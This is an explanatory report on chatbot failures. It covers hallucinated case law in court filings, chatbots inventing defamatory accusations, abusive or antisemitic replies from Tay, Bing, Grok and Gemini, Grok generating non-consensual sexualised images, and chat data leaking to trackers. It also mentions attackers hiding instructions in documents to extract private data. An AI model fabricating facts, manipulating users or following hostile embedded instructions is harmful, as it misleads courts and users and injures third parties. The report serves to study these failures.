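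The Canadian count had risen to 138 decisions by 13 April 2026, with at least 249 fictitious citations between them, according to National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada’s fictitious case law crisis* (2026). Seven of the decisions dated from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 51 from 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a separate search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. In one, a dispute over $21 million between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had made up. The Bureau also counted problems other than invented law, such as a police officer asking Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into the most tear-jerking victim statement it could write.

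Charlotin's database doesn't reliably show which products are to blame. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports, plausibly, that the people who filed hallucinated material had mostly used chatbots, but Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About half of those 117 mentioned ChatGPT or one of its models, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers.

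### What courts punish

Courts have mostly applied rules that predate chatbots. In American federal courts the main one is Rule 11, under which anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring people to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output, but decided that the existing rules were enough.

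In the February 2026 ruling in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misstatements in a single reply brief. The brief was part of an appeal against a sanction that a lower court had imposed on the signing lawyer's colleague for failing to investigate a claim. Most of the fabricated quotations were attributed to real cases, and one to the opponent's own brief. Elrod says that false quotations attributed to real cases are now a common form of the problem and are harder to recognise than fake cases.

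When the court asked the lawyer to explain, she said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. She did not mention AI until the court asked about it directly. The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility.

In many of these cases, courts consider how candid the lawyers were. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who noticed his false citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, and served 90 days of it. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, from June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised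 when they asked to correct the brief.

The largest amount in Vaquill's count, $110,204.38, comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. One side deleted the fake cases it had cited but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court held that this corrected nothing and called it a coverup. The amount is hard to compare with the others because Vaquill's totals mix penalties with awards of the other side's legal fees.

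Most lawyers in the database paid much less or have no payment recorded. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers list a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 list a professional sanction. Some of the other entries list only a warning.

Lawyers remain responsible for errors even when they use a reputable product. In *United States v. Farris*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool sold by Westlaw's owner. The court said the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library cites the case as an example of a legal research system hallucinating even though it retrieves source documents.

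In November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city. When a federal court told her to produce them, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and at a hearing she offered three other cases with similar names. She did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The federal court fined her $7,500.

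When the Ohio court suspended the lawyer indefinitely, it considered her neglect of other clients as well as the four fake citations. Two of those clients had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, and she had not paid any of the penalties that courts had ordered.

Outcomes for people without lawyers vary more. Elrod cites a Mississippi case in which a man suing Amazon had to pay the company's costs of responding to his fabricated citations. Charlotin lists a Maine court that dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and added legal fees, and a Western Australian court that simply rejected the appeal.

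To keep invented cases out of court, Ontario requires parties to certify that every case they cite is authentic, and Canada's Federal Court requires them to disclose AI use. Macintosh Zheng, who is building a citation checker and so has an interest in the matter, objects that people who do not know that chatbots invent cases will sign the certificate in good faith. The objection still seems right. A certificate makes lawyers more careful because they know what it commits them to, but it does little for someone who has no idea how to check a case.

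In all these cases the person who filed the document was responsible. National Magazine complains that every response in Canada has targeted users rather than the companies whose products generated the fake law. This is because a judge deciding whether to punish a false filing has power over the parties and lawyers in the case, and the chatbot's developer is neither.

### Prosecutors and judges

A false citation by a prosecutor is more worrying than one by a private lawyer, because prosecutors use the power of the state. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. In April 2026 she decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done when he was 11. Her written record of the decision cited *R v J*, a supposed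 Court of Appeal case from 2024, three times. The boy's lawyers received the record in October and found that *R v J* did not exist.

The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in her record were not in that case. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. The issue was whether the principles in the record were legally wrong, and the judges rejected the criticisms of them.

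The judgment did not give the source of *R v J*. The Guardian reported that it understood the source to be an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have thought she was using a chatbot.

The CPS had admitted citing hallucinated cases in an extradition appeal earlier in the year. After the second case, it carried out an internal review and reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Guardian's story. Neither Rose nor the Ukrainian account mentions any penalty for the prosecutor.

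Judges have made similar mistakes. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions after lawyers pointed out errors. Neals's opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, and Wingate's order quoted words that were not in the state law at issue. Neals told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate told him that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks, and the judges promised to tighten their procedures.

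An invented case can also reach a judge through a lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared and that relied on two nonexistent cases. When the wife appealed, the lawyer defended the order with more false citations. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500.

### False citations of unknown origin

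Courts can usually establish that a cited case doesn't exist, but often not who or what invented it. In *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska appeal, a lawyer denied using AI for a passage with two fictitious citations. She admitted that she had not checked them properly, but could not explain how they got there.

Newsroom America reports that on 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court struck the two citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. The court did not need to know where the citations came from, because lawyers must verify what they cite whether or not they use AI.

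AI is the most likely explanation for most invented cases, since people rarely make up a plausible name, volume and page by accident. But a lawyer might copy a false citation from a colleague's draft, an old brief or a website without knowing that a chatbot wrote it. In 29 of Macintosh Zheng's 111 Canadian decisions, the court did not conclusively establish the source.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company that puts a chatbot on its website is in a different position from a lawyer who uses one, because the company chose the chatbot and invites customers to rely on its answers.

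After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare for bereaved relatives within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page that said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

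Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected both arguments. It said that one of them amounted to claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it found remarkable. News reports often attributed that description to Air Canada itself. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

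The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on a false statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

*Moffatt* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. It is doubtful that the chatbot was a large language model, since Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. This makes no difference to the legal reasoning, because the tribunal would presumably have reached the same result if an employee had typed the wrong policy onto a web page.

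### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI services and was supposed to draw on the city's web pages. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that it was telling people to break the law. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, although a city law had required them to accept it since 2020.

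The chatbot misstated real laws, which is closer to misdescribing a real case than to inventing one. These mistakes are hard for users to notice because the answers came from an official city website.

Adams acknowledged the errors but kept the chatbot online as a pilot project. The city strengthened the warning on the page, which told users not to treat the answers as legal advice. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for ways to close a budget gap, said he would get rid of the chatbot. He called it unusable and put its cost at around half a million dollars.

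No court held the city responsible. A shop owner fined for following the chatbot's advice would probably have had a weaker case than Moffatt, because American courts very rarely accept an official's wrong advice as a defense for breaking a law. A private company can therefore face more legal risk from its chatbot's mistakes than a government does from giving wrong answers about its own laws.

### False accusations against real people

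Chatbots also invent facts about people. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the document instead, it first replied that it could not open the link, then produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, of embezzling its money.

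Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*, on three grounds, each of which would have been enough:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link, OpenAI's terms said that its answers might be wrong, and Riehl had the real complaint.
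- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The company had worked to reduce false output and warned users about it, and Walters did not show what a careful developer would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the question, and he could not.
- Walters had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages. The only person who read the accusation did not believe it.

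The ruling's first ground is the most open to dispute. A newspaper could not print an accusation of embezzlement and escape liability by adding that some of its stories are wrong. The law professor Eugene Volokh had already made much the same argument about chatbots in 2023. The court's response depended partly on how much Riehl knew, so it would protect OpenAI less well against a plaintiff whose employer or customers believed a false answer.

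A court could also rule differently on fault in another case. A developer cannot know in advance about every false sentence its model might write, but it knows about one once the victim complains. Volokh suggested that a company could be liable if its model keeps repeating an accusation after the company has been warned. Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, had a stronger claim of harm. It sued Google in 2025 because the AI summary above Google's search results included a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River said that customers had cancelled contracts as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year because its chatbot had linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled within a few months and took him on as an adviser on political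 bias, so no court ruled on his claim. In an earlier case, Microsoft's search engine had confused Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with a convicted man of a similar name. A judge sent Battle's claim to private arbitration because he had accepted Microsoft's terms of use.

A German court was more willing to hold a developer responsible. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order barring xAI from repeating Grok's false claim on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Such an order is a smaller step than awarding damages, because a court can issue it without finding that the company was careless.

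European data protection law offers another route, since it requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The reply also contained correct details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. Such a complaint does not require Holmen to show that anyone else read or believed the accusation. noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to stop the model from producing such output.

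Developers cannot easily remove a single false statement from a language model, because the model does not store it as a separate entry they could delete. They can block the output instead. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had said he was convicted for his part in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name. This stopped the false accusation, but it also prevented ChatGPT from giving accurate information about him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

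## How offensive and abusive replies get through

The filter that kept ChatGPT from writing Brian Hood's name only had to match two words. Abuse is harder to block because it can be worded in almost any way, and the same words may be hurtful in one reply and harmless in another. Researchers call a reply toxic if it is hateful, abusive, threatening or sexually degrading.

Language models can write abuse because they learn from text that contains it. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) traces toxic output largely to training text collected from the internet, which inevitably includes hate speech. A model that gets no further treatment will reproduce some of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with non-toxic prompts and found that 4.2% of its outputs were toxic.

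Developers now train their models heavily against offensive and abusive replies, so a modern chatbot usually produces one only when something triggers it. The trigger was different in each of the best-known cases, and Google has never explained what caused one of them.

### Learning from hostile users

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that within a day users had baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is about 100 a minute, too many for anyone to check before they went out.

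Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in its chatbot Tay. Peter Lee, who wrote the company's apology, did not say how the attack worked. PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* reports that many people believed Tay repeated phrases users gave it and also learned them, so it could use them on other people. This is still the usual account. If it is right, the learning was the more serious flaw, because it exposed users to abuse they had done nothing to provoke.

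Most current chatbots cannot fail in quite this way, because a conversation does not change the underlying model. But companies do train later versions on users' conversations. *Optimus* (2025) trained three chatbots on data that included toxic dialogue, and the chatbots then gave toxic replies. Iruda, a South Korean chatbot, also made hateful remarks after being trained on private messages, which were not part of an attack. Still, a company that trains on old conversations has time to remove the abuse first, which Tay's design apparently did not allow.

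### Drift in long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users soon reported that it insulted them, lied to them and tried to manipulate their emotions, according to a news report carried by TechYes. After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* described the problem more gently, saying that in conversations of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or give replies that did not fit the tone Microsoft had designed. Microsoft suspected that long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

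Each time the user sends a message, the application passes the model the conversation so far, and the model writes a likely continuation. After 20 exchanges, the operator's instructions may be a small part of that text. If the user or the chatbot has been hostile for a while, another hostile reply becomes more likely.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this from other chatbots. It collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had chosen to share publicly. On all five, users who wrote more toxic messages got more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Not all of this is imitation, since someone who wants help with the dialogue of a violent film will supply toxic text and get more of it back as part of the task.

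Microsoft responded by limiting users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. It said the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit ended conversations before the model's tendency to drift could show, but did nothing to reduce that tendency. People now work with chatbots for hours at a time, so few companies could use such a limit today.

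### Operator instructions and surrounding code

Grok answers questions publicly on X when users tag its account, so other users can see any bad reply. In May 2025 it repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and published the prompt.

The failure in July was worse. Over the weekend of the 4th, xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. In *No, Grok, No*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes some early results, including a reply claiming that Jewish executives dominated the big Hollywood studios and influenced films with progressive ideologies.

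At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that handled posts before they reached the model. The update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Engadget reproduces the three that xAI later blamed:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

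The next day a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". The name came from an account that was apparently set up to provoke people, and the woman in the picture seems to have had nothing to do with the account. When users asked what the remark meant, Grok said the surname was Jewish and repeated several antisemitic stereotypes.

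Grok named Hitler when asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes another reply that recommended camps. Grok also called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. Neo-Nazi accounts got it to recommend a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

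The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's text replies. xAI also removed the line about politically incorrect claims. A few days later it apologised and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI's engineers had run experiments, some with parts of the instructions removed, to find the lines responsible. They concluded that these lines had made Grok prioritise matching the thread over its own values, so it reinforced any hate speech already there. Bing had also copied its users' tone, but xAI had instructed Grok to do so on a public network full of strangers' posts.

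Musk's comments only partly support xAI's account. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits that account. But on 12 July, within about a day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying language model, which xAI had just said was not to blame. Musk hoped the next version would be better.

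Decent evidence supports xAI's explanation. The private version of Grok was reportedly behaving normally while the public account was posting abuse. If both used the same model, the difference must have come from the instructions or code around it. The experiments also support this, although the apology included no figures from them.

However, an experiment of this kind can only show that the failure depended on those lines. It cannot rule out a fault in the model, because a better model might have been merely rude when given the same lines. Before xAI published its explanation, the blogger thezvi was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and thought that xAI had probably retrained the model as well. xAI later blamed three other lines, which weakens this objection. thezvi also raised the possibility of "emergent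 misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. This was speculation, because outsiders could not inspect xAI's training.

The claim that users had manipulated Grok is harder to defend. The historian Angus Johnston called it "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. The 7 July update may also not explain the Hollywood reply, because the order of events in *No, Grok, No* suggests that the reply came before the update.

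Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathers online all probably contributed. That seems right. The instructions probably triggered the failure, and the training probably made the replies antisemitic rather than just rude.

A smaller failure followed within days. xAI's new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". News of one chatbot failure can therefore cause another when a chatbot searches the web. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of this and notes that the company then changed the prompt again to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on what earlier versions had said.

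It is unclear how common the abuse was, even during those 16 hours. People shared the worst replies they could find, and a screenshot may leave out part of what the user wrote. Over the same few days Grok also gave ordinary answers, including some that criticised Donald Trump.

### An abusive reply without a known cause

In 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing when it suddenly told him that he was "a waste of time and resources" and a burden on society, and asked him to die. Reddy told CBS News that the reply had scared him for more than a day and could have pushed someone who was alone and thinking of self-harm over the edge (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*).

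Google called the reply "non-sensical", said that it violated the company's policies and promised to prevent similar ones. The message was clear, so Google presumably meant that it had nothing to do with the question. Some people online suspected that a user had manipulated Gemini into writing it, and Google did not answer questions about whether this was possible. Reddy denied provoking the reply and told CBS News that he had been asking how to prevent elder abuse.

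Gemini may have produced this reply by chance. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so even a very improbable reply will eventually appear if enough people use the product. The topic may also have made the reply slightly more likely, because texts about abuse sometimes quote abusers. Both ideas are guesses. If chance was the cause, Google, unlike xAI, had no faulty instruction to delete. It could only make such replies rarer through training and try to catch the rest. Gemini already had safety filters against disrespectful and dangerous content, but they did not stop this reply.

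### Abuse that a user asks for

Unlike Reddy, who did not want the reply he got, the people who asked Grok for rape stories wanted them. When a chatbot provides abusive material on request, it fails by not refusing, and the person it harms is usually someone other than the user.

The clearest example is the sexualised images of real people that Grok generated after xAI gave it the ability to edit images in December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated millions of them on X over the following weeks, including images of children. In early 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

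Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often this was still happening between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined some 50,000 in which it had generated an image. In roughly 1,500 of these (about 3%), spread throughout the five weeks, Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person without their consent. About 86% of these conversations targeted a single person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls. Celebrities and online content creators made up about half of the targets, but 23% were private individuals.

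These figures are probably too low. The researchers could not retrieve the images from more than 1,400 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them, and the worst images are the most likely to be missing.

Before social networks had chatbots, making and publishing such an image took a special tool, a photograph of the victim and somewhere to post it. On X, a user could do both with one public request to Grok. Ordinary user feedback is unlikely to reveal the problem because the person who asked for the image has no reason to complain, so reports have to come from the victim or a bystander.

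Many studies of toxicity mix how often a chatbot produces abuse unasked, which measures the risk to its user, with how often it fulfils abusive requests, which measures the risk to everyone else. A chatbot may do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### How training and filters reduce toxicity

Developers can start by removing toxic text from the training data. OpenAI employs large numbers of often poorly paid workers in the global south to do this, according to NPR. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of material. They show it examples of good replies and reward it for the kinds of reply that people prefer.

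*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models explicitly fine-tuned against toxicity produced fewer toxic outputs, and that their worst outputs were milder. The models mostly gave harmless replies to harmless prompts, but toxic prompts still drew toxic replies. For some models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1, the measured probability of a toxic reply to such prompts was above 98%.

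Some offensive replies get through because fine-tuning also teaches a model to do what it is told, which sometimes conflicts with being civil. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) examined toxic replies that Grok posted on X between March and October 2025. In most of them, Grok was following a user's lead on style or tone and put this ahead of its usual limits.

An output filter can block abusive replies that other safeguards fail to prevent. It can do this whatever caused the model to write them, so in principle the same filter could have blocked those from Tay, Bing, Grok and Gemini. On the evening of 8 July 2025, xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, which sounds like such a filter.

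### How toxicity is scored

Most filters and most studies rely on a classifier, a program trained on human-labelled texts to give each new text a score between 0 and 1. The best known is Google's Perspective API, whose score estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic. A score of 0.5 means a reader is about as likely to find the text toxic as not. Researchers often count anything at or above 0.5 as toxic.

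Researchers usually test a model for toxicity by giving it the beginnings of sentences from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts and scoring what it writes next. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), for example, uses 1,200 prompts from the toxic part of this collection. It tests each model with three kinds of system prompt. One only tells the model to continue the text, another tells it to be toxic and the third forbids toxicity.

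There are several ways to summarise the scores, and they can give very different impressions. Suppose a model writes ten replies, of which nine score 0.05 and one scores 0.9. The average is

(9 × 0.05 + 0.9) / 10 = 0.135

which looks mild. The share of replies at or above 0.5 is 10%, and the highest score is 0.9. The highest score also tends to rise with the number of replies, so a researcher who draws 100 replies to each prompt will find worse ones than a researcher who draws ten. Even the names of these measures are unreliable. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* uses "toxicity probability" for the chance of a score of at least 0.5, while *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* describes it as the average score.

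### Where the scores disagree

Yan and colleagues ran two classifiers on the same publicly shared conversations. Detoxify, a free program trained on online comments, marked 1.6% of the chatbots' replies as toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool marked 3.2%. Which chatbot came out worst also depended on the tool, so a ranking based on either one alone would not mean much. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies and 3.7% of Grok's, whereas OpenAI's tool flagged 3.1% of Claude's and 6.3% of Grok's. The figures for Claude come from only 946 conversations. Detoxify tended to flag users' messages more readily, and OpenAI's tool tended to flag chatbots' replies more readily, which the researchers attribute to how the two tools are calibrated for each style of writing.

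People and classifiers also disagree. Fontana and colleagues used an AI model to look for sexualised images of real people, and it flagged 2,643 conversations. Only about 1,500 remained after people checked them, so more than four in ten flags were false alarms.

Classifiers often go wrong because they react to vocabulary. Migliarini and colleagues describe as a safety failure a reply in which Grok, at a user's request, translated a politician's condolences for flood victims in Nepal into the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swear words. The reply was tasteless but hardly an attack on anyone. By contrast, "that surname? Every damn time" contains nothing stronger than "damn", and a reader has to know the antisemitic meme to see what is wrong with it.

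The researchers used Detoxify to screen Grok's public replies over seven months that included July 2025, when Grok was praising Hitler. Detoxify flagged 150 replies as obscene and 63 as insults, but none as threats or as attacks on a group's identity. It may have missed some, but the results don't prove this, because X had deleted many of the July posts and the sample may not have included others. A low toxicity score for a period therefore doesn't rule out a notorious failure during it.

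### What a filter costs

A filter blocks replies whose toxicity score is above a set cutoff. A lower cutoff blocks more abuse but also more harmless replies. Because toxic replies are rare, even a very accurate filter errs mostly by blocking harmless ones.

Suppose a chatbot writes one billion replies, of which 10,000 are toxic. Its filter catches 99% of the toxic replies and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones.

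| | Toxic replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,900 | 999,990 |
| Shown to users | 100 | 998,990,010 |
| Total | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |

The filter lets 100 toxic replies through, any of which could become a news story like Reddy's. It also blocks about a million harmless replies, so only about one in a hundred blocked replies is toxic. If the company raised the cutoff, the filter might block only 0.01% of harmless replies but catch only 90% of toxic ones. It would then block about 100,000 harmless replies and let 1,000 toxic ones through.

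The result depends heavily on how common toxicity is. If 0.09% of the replies were toxic, the share Migliarini and colleagues found for Grok, the original filter would be right nearly half the time it blocked a reply. It would also let 9,000 toxic replies through.

The company could send only the blocked replies to a second program that is slower and more thorough. The slower speed is practical because this program checks only about one reply in a thousand. If it also recognises 99% of the toxic replies and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, about 10,000 harmless replies stay blocked instead of a million, but 199 toxic replies get through instead of 100. This assumes that the two programs make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic, since both may misjudge the same slang or veiled insults.

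False alarms can also do harm. They are likely to affect people with good reason to discuss abuse, such as victims, nurses and historians. A crude filter on the word "abuse" would have blocked Reddy's questions but let through Gemini's reply, which did not contain the word.

### How often current chatbots are toxic

Several recent studies give a rate, but they tested different things and counted toxicity in different ways.

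| Study | What it tested | Counted as toxic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* | GPT-2, non-toxic prompts | Score above 0.5 | 4.2% |
| *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* | OLMo, an open model, on 1,000 mixed prompts | Yes-or-no classifier | 0.6% |
| Yan and colleagues | Shared conversations with five chatbots, 2023–2025 | Detoxify score above 0.1 | 1.6% |
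| Yan and colleagues | The same conversations | Flag from OpenAI's tool | 3.2% |
| Migliarini and colleagues | Grok's public replies on X, March–October 2025 | Detoxify score above 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the category | 0.09% |

The two studies of real use both include Grok, but their rates of toxic replies for it differ by a factor of about 40. The rate was 3.7% in the shared conversations, as scored by Detoxify, and 0.09% on X. Much of the gap probably comes from the cutoffs, since a reply that scores 0.2 counts as toxic in one study but not in the other. The shared conversations also took place in Grok's own app, where people may ask for things they would not request in public.

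Neither study gives a separate rate for unprompted toxic replies, which is the number a worried user would want. Migliarini and colleagues come closest, reporting that the 366 toxic replies they found, 0.09% of Grok's replies in their sample, were rarely unprompted. The unprompted share must therefore be well below 0.09%. Migliarini and colleagues regard the 0.09% as a minimum, because X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them. Yan and colleagues' sample has a different bias, since people choose which conversations to share. They may share a toxic reply because it is shocking, or keep an embarrassing conversation to themselves.

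An average over months is also a poor guide to the risk on a particular day. Tay and Grok each produced their most notorious replies within a single day. Someone who used Grok on X on 8 July 2025 probably faced a much higher risk of abuse than the seven-month average.

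## How private conversations and personal data leak

A message to a chatbot passes through several computers, often belonging to different companies. Scripts on the web page can read it while it is still in the browser. The application's server sends it to a computer that runs the model, sometimes through a broker that looks for the cheapest one. The application then stores the message and the reply. Later the user may create a public link to the conversation, or the company may train a new model on it.

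Private text can leak at any of these points. Sometimes anyone with a search engine can read it, and sometimes it only reaches an advertising company's computers. Attackers can also get a chatbot to send them private data by hiding instructions in a document or web page it reads.

### Trackers on the chat page

Many websites contain trackers, small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that record what visitors do. Site owners add them to measure traffic and learn which advertisements bring in customers. A tracker usually reports the title and address of the page. On a shop's website, the title might be the name of a shoe. A chatbot's website often titles each conversation with a summary of the user's question, so a tracker there reports what people ask about.

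In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) measured how often this happens. In May 2026 they tested 42 chatbot websites, 25 of them general and 17 for education, health or law. On the general sites they asked about the weather, asked for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and switched between the two conversations. On the specialised sites they asked one ordinary question and one sensitive one, for example about the user's immigration status. They recorded all outgoing traffic and searched it for their prompts, the conversation titles and the email addresses they had registered with.

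| What the site sent to outside tracking companies | General sites (25) | Specialised sites (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation titles | 13 | 8 |
| The user's exact words | 4 | 5 |
| Titles, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Titles and email address to the same company | 8 | 7 |

Twenty-one sites leaked titles and nine leaked verbatim prompts. These totals count the study tool iAsk twice, because its "companion mode" for emotional support has a separate entry. Companion mode was the only health service that leaked conversations.

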